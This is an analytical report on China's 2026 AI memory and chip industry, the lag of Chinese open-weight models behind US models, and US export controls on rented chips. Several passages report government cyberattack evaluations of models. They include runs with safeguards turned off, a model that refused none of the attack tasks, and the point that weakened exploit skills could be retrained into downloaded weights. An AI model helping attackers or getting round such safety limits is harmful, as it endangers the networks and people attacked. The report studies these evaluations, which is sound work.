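If each layer bonds successfully 95% of the time, 0.95⁸, or 66%, of eight-layer stacks will work. With twelve layers, the figure falls to 54%. Raising the success rate per layer to 99% brings the eight-layer figure up to 92%. Small improvements in bonding therefore save a lot of memory, because each failed stack wastes the good dies inside it.

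Losses from making the dies compound with losses from stacking them. HardverFokusz.hu appears to put CXMT's yield, the share of its output that works, at 30% for dies and 70% for stacking, which gives 21% overall. CXMT would then have to make 38 dies for every working stack of eight. A company with an overall yield of 70% would need 11 or 12.

### How far CXMT has got

At the time of the December 2024 ban, CXMT was still at HBM2. In February 2026, AI Frontiers reported that CXMT was skipping a generation to develop HBM3, and estimated that it was three to four years behind the leading companies.

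In October Reuters reported that CXMT would start limited production of HBM3E within two months, even though only 20% to 30% of its output worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) summarises the report and says that CXMT had sent several Chinese chip designers samples of a standard version and of an update meant to improve yields. One of Reuters' two anonymous sources said that the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. Reuters also reported that it would probably cost more than foreign memory. *중 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026) lists Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, and Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head among the customers testing it.

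*長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026) compares newer estimates of CXMT's yield that two banks published in early December. Morgan Stanley put the yield at about 40% and said mass production had begun in November. Nomura estimated about 25% after final testing. The banks may have been measuring different stages. If 40% of the dies work and 70% of the stacking succeeds, the combined yield would be 28%, which is close to Nomura's figure.

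Low yields are normal for a new product. 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026), a Chinese technology report, cites earlier accounts that Samsung and SK Hynix had HBM3E yields of only 10% to 20% when they started in 2024. DIGITIMES's *三星HBM4良率衝近80% 「黃金良率」助攻擴大供應* (2026) reports that Samsung raised the yield of its newer HBM4 from under 60% to nearly 80% in about half a year. Morgan Stanley's report gives CXMT's target as 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027, which would be fast but not unprecedented. But CXMT has less experience than Samsung and can't freely buy the machines it might need to fix a problem.

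"Mass production" does not necessarily mean large quantities either. On 25 November, Downing (2026) wrote in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

### Profits from the memory shortage

CXMT can tolerate a slow start because its main business is booming. AI companies' demand for memory has caused a worldwide DRAM shortage, which Morgan Stanley estimates at about 17% in 2026 and 15% in 2027. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) reports that CXMT had revenue of 269 billion yuan (about $40 billion) in the first nine months of 2026 and moved into profit. Its share of the world's DRAM revenue doubled to 10% in the year to mid-2026. Its Shanghai share listing in July raised 57.9 billion yuan (about $8.6 billion) for a new manufacturing process, HBM3 research and more factory capacity, according to TechNews 科技新報's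 *長鑫存儲上市募資 579 億人民幣！推進下一階段 DRAM 與產能布局* (2026).

The shortage also makes HBM less attractive for CXMT to produce. Ordinary DRAM sells at a high price and needs no stacking, while most of an HBM wafer currently goes to waste. Unless the government intervenes, Chinese chip designers must compete with buyers of ordinary memory for CXMT's production capacity.

CXMT's factories depend on imported machines from ASML, Tokyo Electron and the US companies Applied Materials and Lam Research. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that found CXMT had probably bought enough equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027, after which it would struggle to expand or develop newer generations. But Nomura expects the company to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 280,000 a year earlier, and puts its goal for 2030 at about 600,000. A stockpile of machines won't last that long, so CXMT must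 be counting on further imports, Chinese replacements or both.

CXMT is building a 17.1-billion-yuan plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM, but its completion date has slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year.

### How many AI chips could Chinese memory equip?

In February 2026 AI Frontiers estimated that Chinese companies would make about 7 million HBM "dies" during the year, mostly HBM3. It said that this would be enough for about 600,000 AI chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, if each used eight stacks and 70% of the packaged chips worked. The calculation must have been

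7 million ÷ 8 × 0.7 = 612,500

This is correct only if the 7 million are complete stacks. If they were single dies, with eight to a stack, they would make 875,000 stacks, enough for only about 77,000 working chips.

Even with the wording corrected, the estimate looks too high for 2026. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had forecast that Huawei could make at most about 300,000 Ascend 910C chips that year without foreign memory, and CXMT did not start mass-producing HBM3E until November. Morgan Stanley expects China's HBM3E output in 2027 to be enough for about 800,000 AI chips, so output on the scale that AI Frontiers predicted may arrive about a year late. By the same forecast, more than 80% of the AI chips China ships in 2027 will lack domestic HBM3E and will need foreign memory, an older kind of HBM or something cheaper.

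The specialised machines, the delayed stacking plant and the high price of ordinary DRAM are more plausible limits than a shortage of silicon wafers. Making 800,000 chips with eight stacks each takes 6.4 million stacks. A standard wafer holds roughly 580 dies of 110 square millimetres, so at an overall yield of 25% it produces about 18 working stacks. CXMT would therefore need about 30,000 wafers a month, less than a tenth of its capacity.

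### Huawei's own memory

Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would use memory of its own design in its Ascend 950 chips. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) describes two kinds. HiBL 1.0 is cheaper and is meant for reading prompts and for recommendation systems, while HiZQ 2.0 is faster and is meant for training models and writing answers. Huawei can put the cheaper memory on chips that only read prompts and save the faster kind for work limited by memory bandwidth.

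Huawei has not said who makes either one. AI Frontiers suggested CXMT, or Huawei itself working with partners. If Downing is right that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, Huawei is getting only small quantities from Chinese factories, or some of the silicon in the memory comes from abroad.

The next chip will need much better memory. According to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 GB of memory and 9,600 GB/s of bandwidth. If it uses eight stacks, each must supply 1,200 GB/s, close to the maximum for HBM3E. Eight stacks at HBM3's maximum would provide only about 6,600 GB/s. CXMT's memory reportedly performs more like HBM3. This may explain why Huawei, as Stan reported, told customers that the 960DT would mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

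Huawei is also working on a more unusual design, which it will present at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027. It has five layers and 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4, so a stack can move twice as much data at the same speed per line, or the same amount at half the speed. Huawei joins the layers by hybrid bonding, which connects copper directly to copper without the tiny solder bumps of older stacks. It bonds whole wafers before cutting them into dies.

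Bonding whole wafers is quick but lowers yield, because the factory can't remove bad dies first. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work and the bad ones are randomly placed, only 59% of five-layer stacks contain no bad die. If 70% work, the figure is 17%. Manufacturers can build in spare circuits to repair some faults, but the underlying DRAM has to be good. Nobody outside Huawei knows whether the design will go into an Ascend chip.

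Sohail (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions*, cites a South Korean report that CXMT is turning to custom "3D" memory, which designers can combine with a processor in a single 3D chip. Chinese companies have made several samples and are working on projects for customers. Sohail presents this as an alternative to HBM for a company that can't get the equipment to make it, but CXMT started making HBM3E four months later. Whether 3D memory can match HBM for inference is still unknown, as are its cost and its yield in volume production.

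### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

According to Huawei's September 2025 specifications, the Ascend 950 chips can perform one quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. That is a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, about half the H100's.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Ceiling for one user, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 GB | 1,600 GB/s | 53 |
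| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 GB | 4,000 GB/s | 133 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 160 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 192 GB | 8,000 GB/s | 267 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 288 GB | 22,000 GB/s | 733 |

*Published specifications, with Ascend memory figures from 东方财富网's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示自研HBM、逻辑堆叠等技术* (2026). TPP uses 8-bit speeds. The last column is for a model with 30 billion one-byte parameters and an empty cache.*

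Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, calculates more than 17 times as fast as Huawei's 950DT but reads memory only five and a half times as fast. Huawei is therefore much closer to Nvidia in text generation than in training. The gap in calculation has been growing partly because the 950 calculates more slowly than Huawei's earlier 910C. The 910C, which combines two processor dies, has a TPP of about 12,000, 50% more than the 950.

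Memory costs are making the Ascend chips more expensive. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card in September, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. An H200 still costs three times as much as a 950DT, based on the unofficial price of about $900,000 for an eight-chip server, but has only twice the TPP and 20% more bandwidth. Some of the price difference pays for the rest of the server, but it also suggests that buyers value Nvidia's software and reliability, which TPP and bandwidth don't measure.

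### Linking weaker chips together

A company without fast chips can connect a larger number of slower ones. It splits a model across them so that each chip stores and computes only part of it. The chips' speeds and memory bandwidths add up as long as the links between them can carry the data.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips through thousands of optical connections. Patel, Nishball and Xie compared it in 2025 with an Nvidia system of 72 Blackwell chips. Huawei's system had about 1.7 times the computing speed and twice the memory bandwidth, but it used roughly four times as much electricity, or more than twice as much per operation.

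China can probably afford the extra electricity. The Nvidia system draws about 145 kilowatts, and Huawei's draws about 435 kilowatts more. At six cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference would add about $230,000 a year, which is little compared with the price of hundreds of AI chips. A large cluster also needs more buildings, cooling and grid connections, but China can build these without American permission.

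Linking more chips together makes up for slower processors, but it also uses more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the component that China finds hardest to make. The 910C and the Blackwell chip each use eight HBM stacks, so the Huawei system contains 3,072 stacks and the Nvidia system 576. The Huawei system uses more than five times as many stacks to reach 1.7 times the Nvidia system's calculating speed.

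### Which models Chinese chips have trained

The best-documented examples come from Huawei. In 2025 it trained Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips. It also trained Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters and is slightly larger than DeepSeek-V3, on about 6,000. Huawei reported that its chips averaged 30% of their peak speed during training. DeepSeek's H800s ran at about 39% of their 16-bit peak, partly because they did some of the arithmetic in 8 bits, so Huawei had shown that a large training run on Ascend chips could be reasonably efficient. The speech-technology company iFlytek also trains its Spark models on Huawei hardware, and Z.ai used it to train GLM-Image, an image generator released in January 2026.

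The Chinese models that have come closest to the frontier have mostly been trained on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and Moonshot used the same chip for Kimi K2. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, encouraged by the authorities, had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips but had gone back to Nvidia after persistent technical problems. It still planned to use Huawei's chips for inference, and later tested V4's inference software on them.

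Inference is an easier place to start than training. If a chip fails while handling a customer's request, the provider can send it to another chip. In a training run, thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, and one failure can stop them all. Engineers can also check a chip's output against that of an Nvidia chip running the same model, whereas a small numerical error in training may damage the model for days before anyone notices.

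Huawei, iFlytek and Z.ai are also all on the US Entity List, while DeepSeek is not. The companies that US rules restrict most have thus done more of their training on Chinese chips, as we would expect if the controls pushed them towards domestic hardware. But there are only a few cases, and Huawei would want to promote its own chips anyway.

### Did the controls build this industry or hold it back?

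China's chip industry is older than the controls on AI chips. Huawei released the first Ascend 910 in 2019, and CXMT was already a large company before the HBM ban. Most of CXMT's recent growth comes from selling ordinary DRAM during a worldwide shortage, and it has much more to do with global AI demand than with US export rules.

There is a stronger case that the controls created the market for Chinese HBM, which had little demand before the ban. T-Head and Cambricon have since been testing memory that is slower than SK Hynix's and will probably cost more. They would have little reason to do this if they could buy from SK Hynix. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, also links CXMT's decision to start production with such poor yields to China's memory shortage.

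The ban has so far been mostly a burden for makers of AI chips, in line with Patel and colleagues' forecasts of Ascend production with and without foreign memory. Cambricon's sales fell short of expectations as supplies tightened.

The HBM ban gives CXMT customers, while the limits on equipment make it harder to serve them. US policy has been much stricter about memory than about equipment, since CXMT has stayed off the Entity List and could stockpile tools for years of production. This combination favors a Chinese memory company, which gets a home market without its strongest competitors and can still buy much of what it needs to supply that market.

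If CXMT's yields reach South Korean levels, the ban would hurt Chinese chip designers much less, while still protecting CXMT from Samsung and SK Hynix. Only the equipment controls would then slow China down, and CXMT's stock of imported machines may run short at about the same time.

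## 2026: how far Chinese open models trail

Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in mid-July 2026, came within three points of the leading US model on an independent index of general ability. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts who thought K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". About a week after the launch, the British and US governments published a joint test of K3's ability to attack computers. K3 scored 32.2%, while leading US models averaged 76.2%.

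In October Moonshot followed K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training by trial and error on practical tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis also ranked it second on its Intelligence Index, with a score of 55 compared with 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for three other leading US models. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, adds that K3.1 Pro beat new models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta.

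### Counting the days

A difference of three points means little to anyone who doesn't know the index, so many comparisons convert it into time:

lag = date the open model's weights came out − date a closed model first reached the same score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this to Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. K3.1 Pro scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. No better open model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, then scored 368.

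The lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for K3, with no clear trend. The measured lag also depends on the index used. Fable 5.1 at least matched K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index but scored two points lower on the same firm's Intelligence Index, so a count based on that index would start from a different model's release.

Averaging over several releases, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January, or eight points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Kimi K2.6, one of the best open models, scored 151.6 when it came out in April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. Single scores are uncertain, though, and Epoch's range for K2.6, 148 to 159, overlaps its range of 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5, a leading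 US model released the same week.

In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average gap at 3 months and 7 points, so by that measure open models had since fallen slightly further behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Intelligence Index, instead found that the lag shrank from almost 10 months for DeepSeek-V3 to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026.

A lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders improve. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, differ by about eight points on Epoch's index. Anthropic gained eight points in about ten weeks, going from 166 with Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*) to 174 with Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If US progress sped up like this and Chinese labs stayed eight points behind, their lag in months would shrink.

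Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each new kind. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and about five months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues count as the start of the agent era because of its reliability. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher on the tests but was no better to use, and open models matched its score after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each generation. This is consistent with Epoch's finding, because the leaders keep improving while others catch up with their earlier models. The trend rests on only three generations, and it might not appear if the boundaries between them were drawn elsewhere.

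### Why the answers differ

How far Chinese open models trail closed US ones depends heavily on the task. Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups compared it with closed US models. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers both general ability and hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 70 narrow hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network. That attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, according to The Decoder.

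| Test of GLM-5.2 | Comparable closed model | Its release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 103 days |
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 131 days |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 131 days |
| CAISI, general ability | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 187 days |
| Cloutier and colleagues, agent tasks | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 187 days |
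| AISI's network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 204 days |

*Release dates of the US models from Epoch AI.*

AISI combines its two tests to estimate a gap of four to seven months. Long tasks can produce a larger gap because small differences in accuracy compound at each step. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a 32-step task 52% of the time, while one at 95% will complete it only 19% of the time. Real agents can often retry a failed step, which makes the difference smaller, but a weaker model is worse at noticing its mistakes.

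Another reason is that developers can prepare for public tests. They can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a well-known benchmark, or fail to remove its answers from the training text. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests they selected, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

A comparison of open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, made before K3 came out, was an attempt to measure this effect. It set score thresholds for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open model reached each one. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. The gap had been smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

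Some of the difference may come from how people run private tests. Testers often use an outside company to run a Chinese model so that its developer can't see the questions, and a badly configured server can lower the model's score. US companies also had some access to a few of the "private" benchmarks, which may have raised their models' scores. Both problems would make the gap on private tests look too large.

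The eight-to-ten-month figure is probably out of date. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the Progress Index when its weights came out, and about five months behind in AISI's newest tests on simulated networks. The lag is still longer on unfamiliar tasks, but both figures are much lower than in the earlier comparison. Comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of keeping test questions private, because AISI tested only hacking. The joint government test of K3 also used a public benchmark and still found a very large gap, so the secrecy of the questions can't fully explain the lag.

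Testers usually give every model the same number of attempts or tokens, but buyers also care about price. K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5, so if both models use the same number of tokens, the budget for one Opus 5.5 attempt pays for about two with K3.1 Pro. A model that solves a problem in 30% of single attempts will solve it at least once in two attempts 51% of the time. The second attempt only helps if a failed attempt does no harm and the user can tell which answer is right. A token limit can also disadvantage Chinese models that write more before they answer, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did.

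### What the hacking tests found

The joint test used ExploitBench. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), this benchmark measures whether a model can develop a complete attack from a known vulnerability. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which scored 24.4%. But K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models did so in 20.

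ExploitBench evidently gives credit for partial progress, since K3 scored 32.2% without ever taking full control. Converting that score into a lag in months would require knowing when a US model first reached it, and Shen's report does not name the US models. Still, the result shows that a model can be close to the frontier in general ability but far behind in a particular skill.

Other tests of open models gave mixed results. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's index of hacking ability in October. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that the older GLM-5.2 matched leading US models. They tested investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, neither of which requires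 writing a working attack.

On 8 December AISI published a test of K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) concludes that the model matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, and that the gap had "broadly held" since July. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did.

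Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better, since a model that succeeds three times in ten could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The comparison with current US models is clearer. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models did so in every completed run, with their safeguards turned off.

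K3.1 Pro's results may understate what its weights can do. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing it. Someone who downloads the weights could try to restore that ability with further training. But AISI did not have to modify the model to test it, because it refused none of the tasks. Each successful attack cost about $42.

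A model that trails by six months can still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the vulnerabilities from security fixes that had not yet reached users. AISI's tests used simulated networks with no human defenders, so they are weaker evidence about attacks on a well-protected company.

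### Open against closed, Chinese against American

The best open models are currently Chinese and the best closed ones American, so comparing the two countries' best models also means comparing open models with closed ones. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware report on a Mozilla study, compares Chinese open models with leading US products. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from nationality and how much from publishing weights.

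The two gaps have not always coincided. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, it was 71 days behind the closed frontier, but that gap was between American companies. The best American open model is now Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323 on the Progress Index when its weights came out on 1 December 2026, 175 days after Fable 5 reached that level. Ergo is further behind closed American models than K3.1 Pro is, and it trails the best Chinese open model by about three months.

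A comparison of countries should also include closed Chinese models. In Epoch's data from May, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, slightly less than the open Kimi K2.6 released the same day. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the scores suggest that open models were then a reasonable guide to China's best. They would become a worse guide if Chinese labs began to keep their strongest models private, as the government has discussed. Open models would then fall further behind closed ones even if China had not fallen further behind the United States.

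The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro from 23 October, 12 days before it released the weights. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind as an open model, but 52 days behind if the question is when a Chinese company first offered a model that good.

### Models that outsiders can't test

All these dates refer to models that outsiders could test. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Anthropic's Fable 5, assuming its training ended in mid-February 2026.

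The lag between the companies' best internal models is

internal lag = public lag + US delay before release − Chinese delay before release

If Anthropic kept Fable 5.1 private for 114 days and Moonshot kept K3.1 Pro private for 30, Moonshot was 136 days behind rather than 52. This example may exaggerate the gap, because Fable 5.1 was an update, and companies can probably test and release an update faster than a new model. Anthropic and OpenAI together released a model every 51 days on average over the past year, which also suggests many release delays are short.

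Chinese labs also have unreleased models, but they have less reason to hold them back. They need good public results to attract investors and customers, while the leading US companies already have customers and can use a stronger model internally for research. Public scores therefore probably understate the US lead, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

However, delays can't easily explain why the public lag has shrunk. A delay can make followers look closer than they are, but it would make them appear to catch up only if it grew over time. Cloutier and colleagues note that long safety tests are not new, and the delay they report for GPT-4 is almost twice as long as the one they assume for Fable 5.

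### How the followers keep up

The first company to train a new kind of model has to find out whether the idea works, and its competitors learn that it does when the model comes out. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one lab makes an advance, and others identify its important parts and reproduce it in their own models. OpenAI published little about how it trained o1-preview, but DeepSeek had a comparable reasoning model 130 days later.

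Catching up to an existing model can also take much less computation than training that model did. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations and Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴, about one-eleventh as many. K2.5 came out almost six months later and scored within two points of GPT-5. Epoch calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and the estimate leaves out failed experiments, which OpenAI may have needed more of because it went first. Even if the estimate were several times too high, Moonshot would still have used much less computation.

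Chinese researchers also publish their methods and learn from one another, and some companies rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. More chips help most when a lab already knows how to use them well. Moonshot attributes the improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro to substantially more computation in the later stages of training rather than to a new model design.

Interconnects suggests that closed companies may be able to train models directly on feedback from their users, an advantage that is harder to copy. The companies with the most paying customers would get the most feedback, which is one reason Interconnects considers the future gap more a matter of economics than of ability.

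### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. Companies ordinarily do this with their own models, as DeepSeek did when it used outputs from its R1 series to teach V3 to reason. US companies object when competitors distill their models, which their terms of service forbid.

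OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but it did not publish the data. In a paper on R1 in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included some text written by OpenAI's models.

Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and that Moonshot accounted for 3.4 million of them. It said it had linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses and details of their requests. Outsiders can't check this without the records, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much any model improved as a result.

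In June, Graphistry's researchers similarly suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Similar answers or scores are weak evidence of copying, because models trained on the same web pages and tested on the same tasks tend to become alike. Distillation that breaks a company's terms is also not necessarily illegal.

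Distillation could still have helped. If Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, they would contain 17 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what DeepSeek used in V3's main training. That is far too little to supply most of a model's knowledge. But later training uses much less text, and good examples of how to plan a long task or correct a mistake could be useful at that stage. A developer can also use a stronger model to grade its own model's work.

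The timing limits how much of K3.1 Pro's performance distillation can explain. Moonshot released the model only 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out, which would have left little time to collect Fable's answers, train on them and test the result. Moonshot could have used older US models, but imitating them alone would not normally produce a model that beats Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. Trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, which DeepSeek used for R1, can make a model better than the ones it imitated.

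If Chinese labs depend mainly on distillation, they should fall further behind when US companies make it harder. Anthropic said in February that it had improved its detection of accounts used for distillation, but AISI found no clear increase in the hacking gap between July and December. This is only weak evidence that distillation is unimportant, because nobody outside the companies knows how many accounts still got through.

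## 2026: export rules reach rented computers and the models themselves

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country. The US government then restricted such rentals. It had gone further in June, when it required a licence for foreigners to use two of Anthropic's models. In October, China proposed its own export controls on AI technology.

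### Chinese companies as tenants

A cloud provider's customers use its chips over the internet, while the chips stay where they are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in January 2009 that selling computing capacity this way was not an export and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

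The 2023 rule also required a licence to buy chips for a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, a requirement that did not apply to companies renting chips. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the question was whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences.

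Chinese companies have rented chips since the early days of the controls. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that the speech-technology company iFlytek used Nvidia A100s through third parties. The known deals have since become much larger. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. Chinese customers have also reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

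| Cluster | TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Time to repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the November 2026 rule | 12 million | 760 | 146 days |
| DeepSeek's own cluster for V3 | 32 million | 2,048 | 54 days |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 83 million | 5,200 | 21 days |
| Tencent, Japan | 540 million | 34,000 | 3 days |

*Calculated from published chip speeds, taking INF Tech's chips to be B200s and assuming V3's efficiency throughout. Large clusters lose some speed to communication, so the last figure is a minimum.*

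Tan considers INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train one, which is roughly true for the largest US models but not for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 took about 18 times as much computation as V3's main training, and INF Tech's chips would need more than a year to do that much. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took only about three times as much as V3, so the same chips could have trained it in about two months.

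The evidence on particular models is thin. *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026) cites a November 2025 Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres. Tan thinks both companies have relied mainly on such rentals for their most advanced models. Neither account includes the models' names or the number of chips. If they are right, the success of Alibaba's Qwen models is weak evidence of what a lab can do with the chips available inside China. DeepSeek-V3 is better evidence, because DeepSeek trained it on its own cluster.

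### The November 2026 rule

BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that a BIS rule had never before been written outside BIS. A dispute inside the government may explain the change. According to 황, Axios had reported days earlier that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was holding up tougher enforcement that Trump had ordered.

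Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips or servers to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The limit applies to the combined total for all such customers of the data centre and equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s.

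Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing one service among several buildings, because the rule counts "linked" data centres together. These are centres that share resources, balance workloads and copy data among themselves as a single system. The rule also applies if an operator installs chips for permitted customers and later gives Chinese companies access to those chips. It doesn't cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately from a processor, which the December 2024 rule already restricts and which provides no computing power to rent on its own.

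Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions" if they continue. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS makes "contestable" assertions in the rule about whether some earlier rentals were legal.

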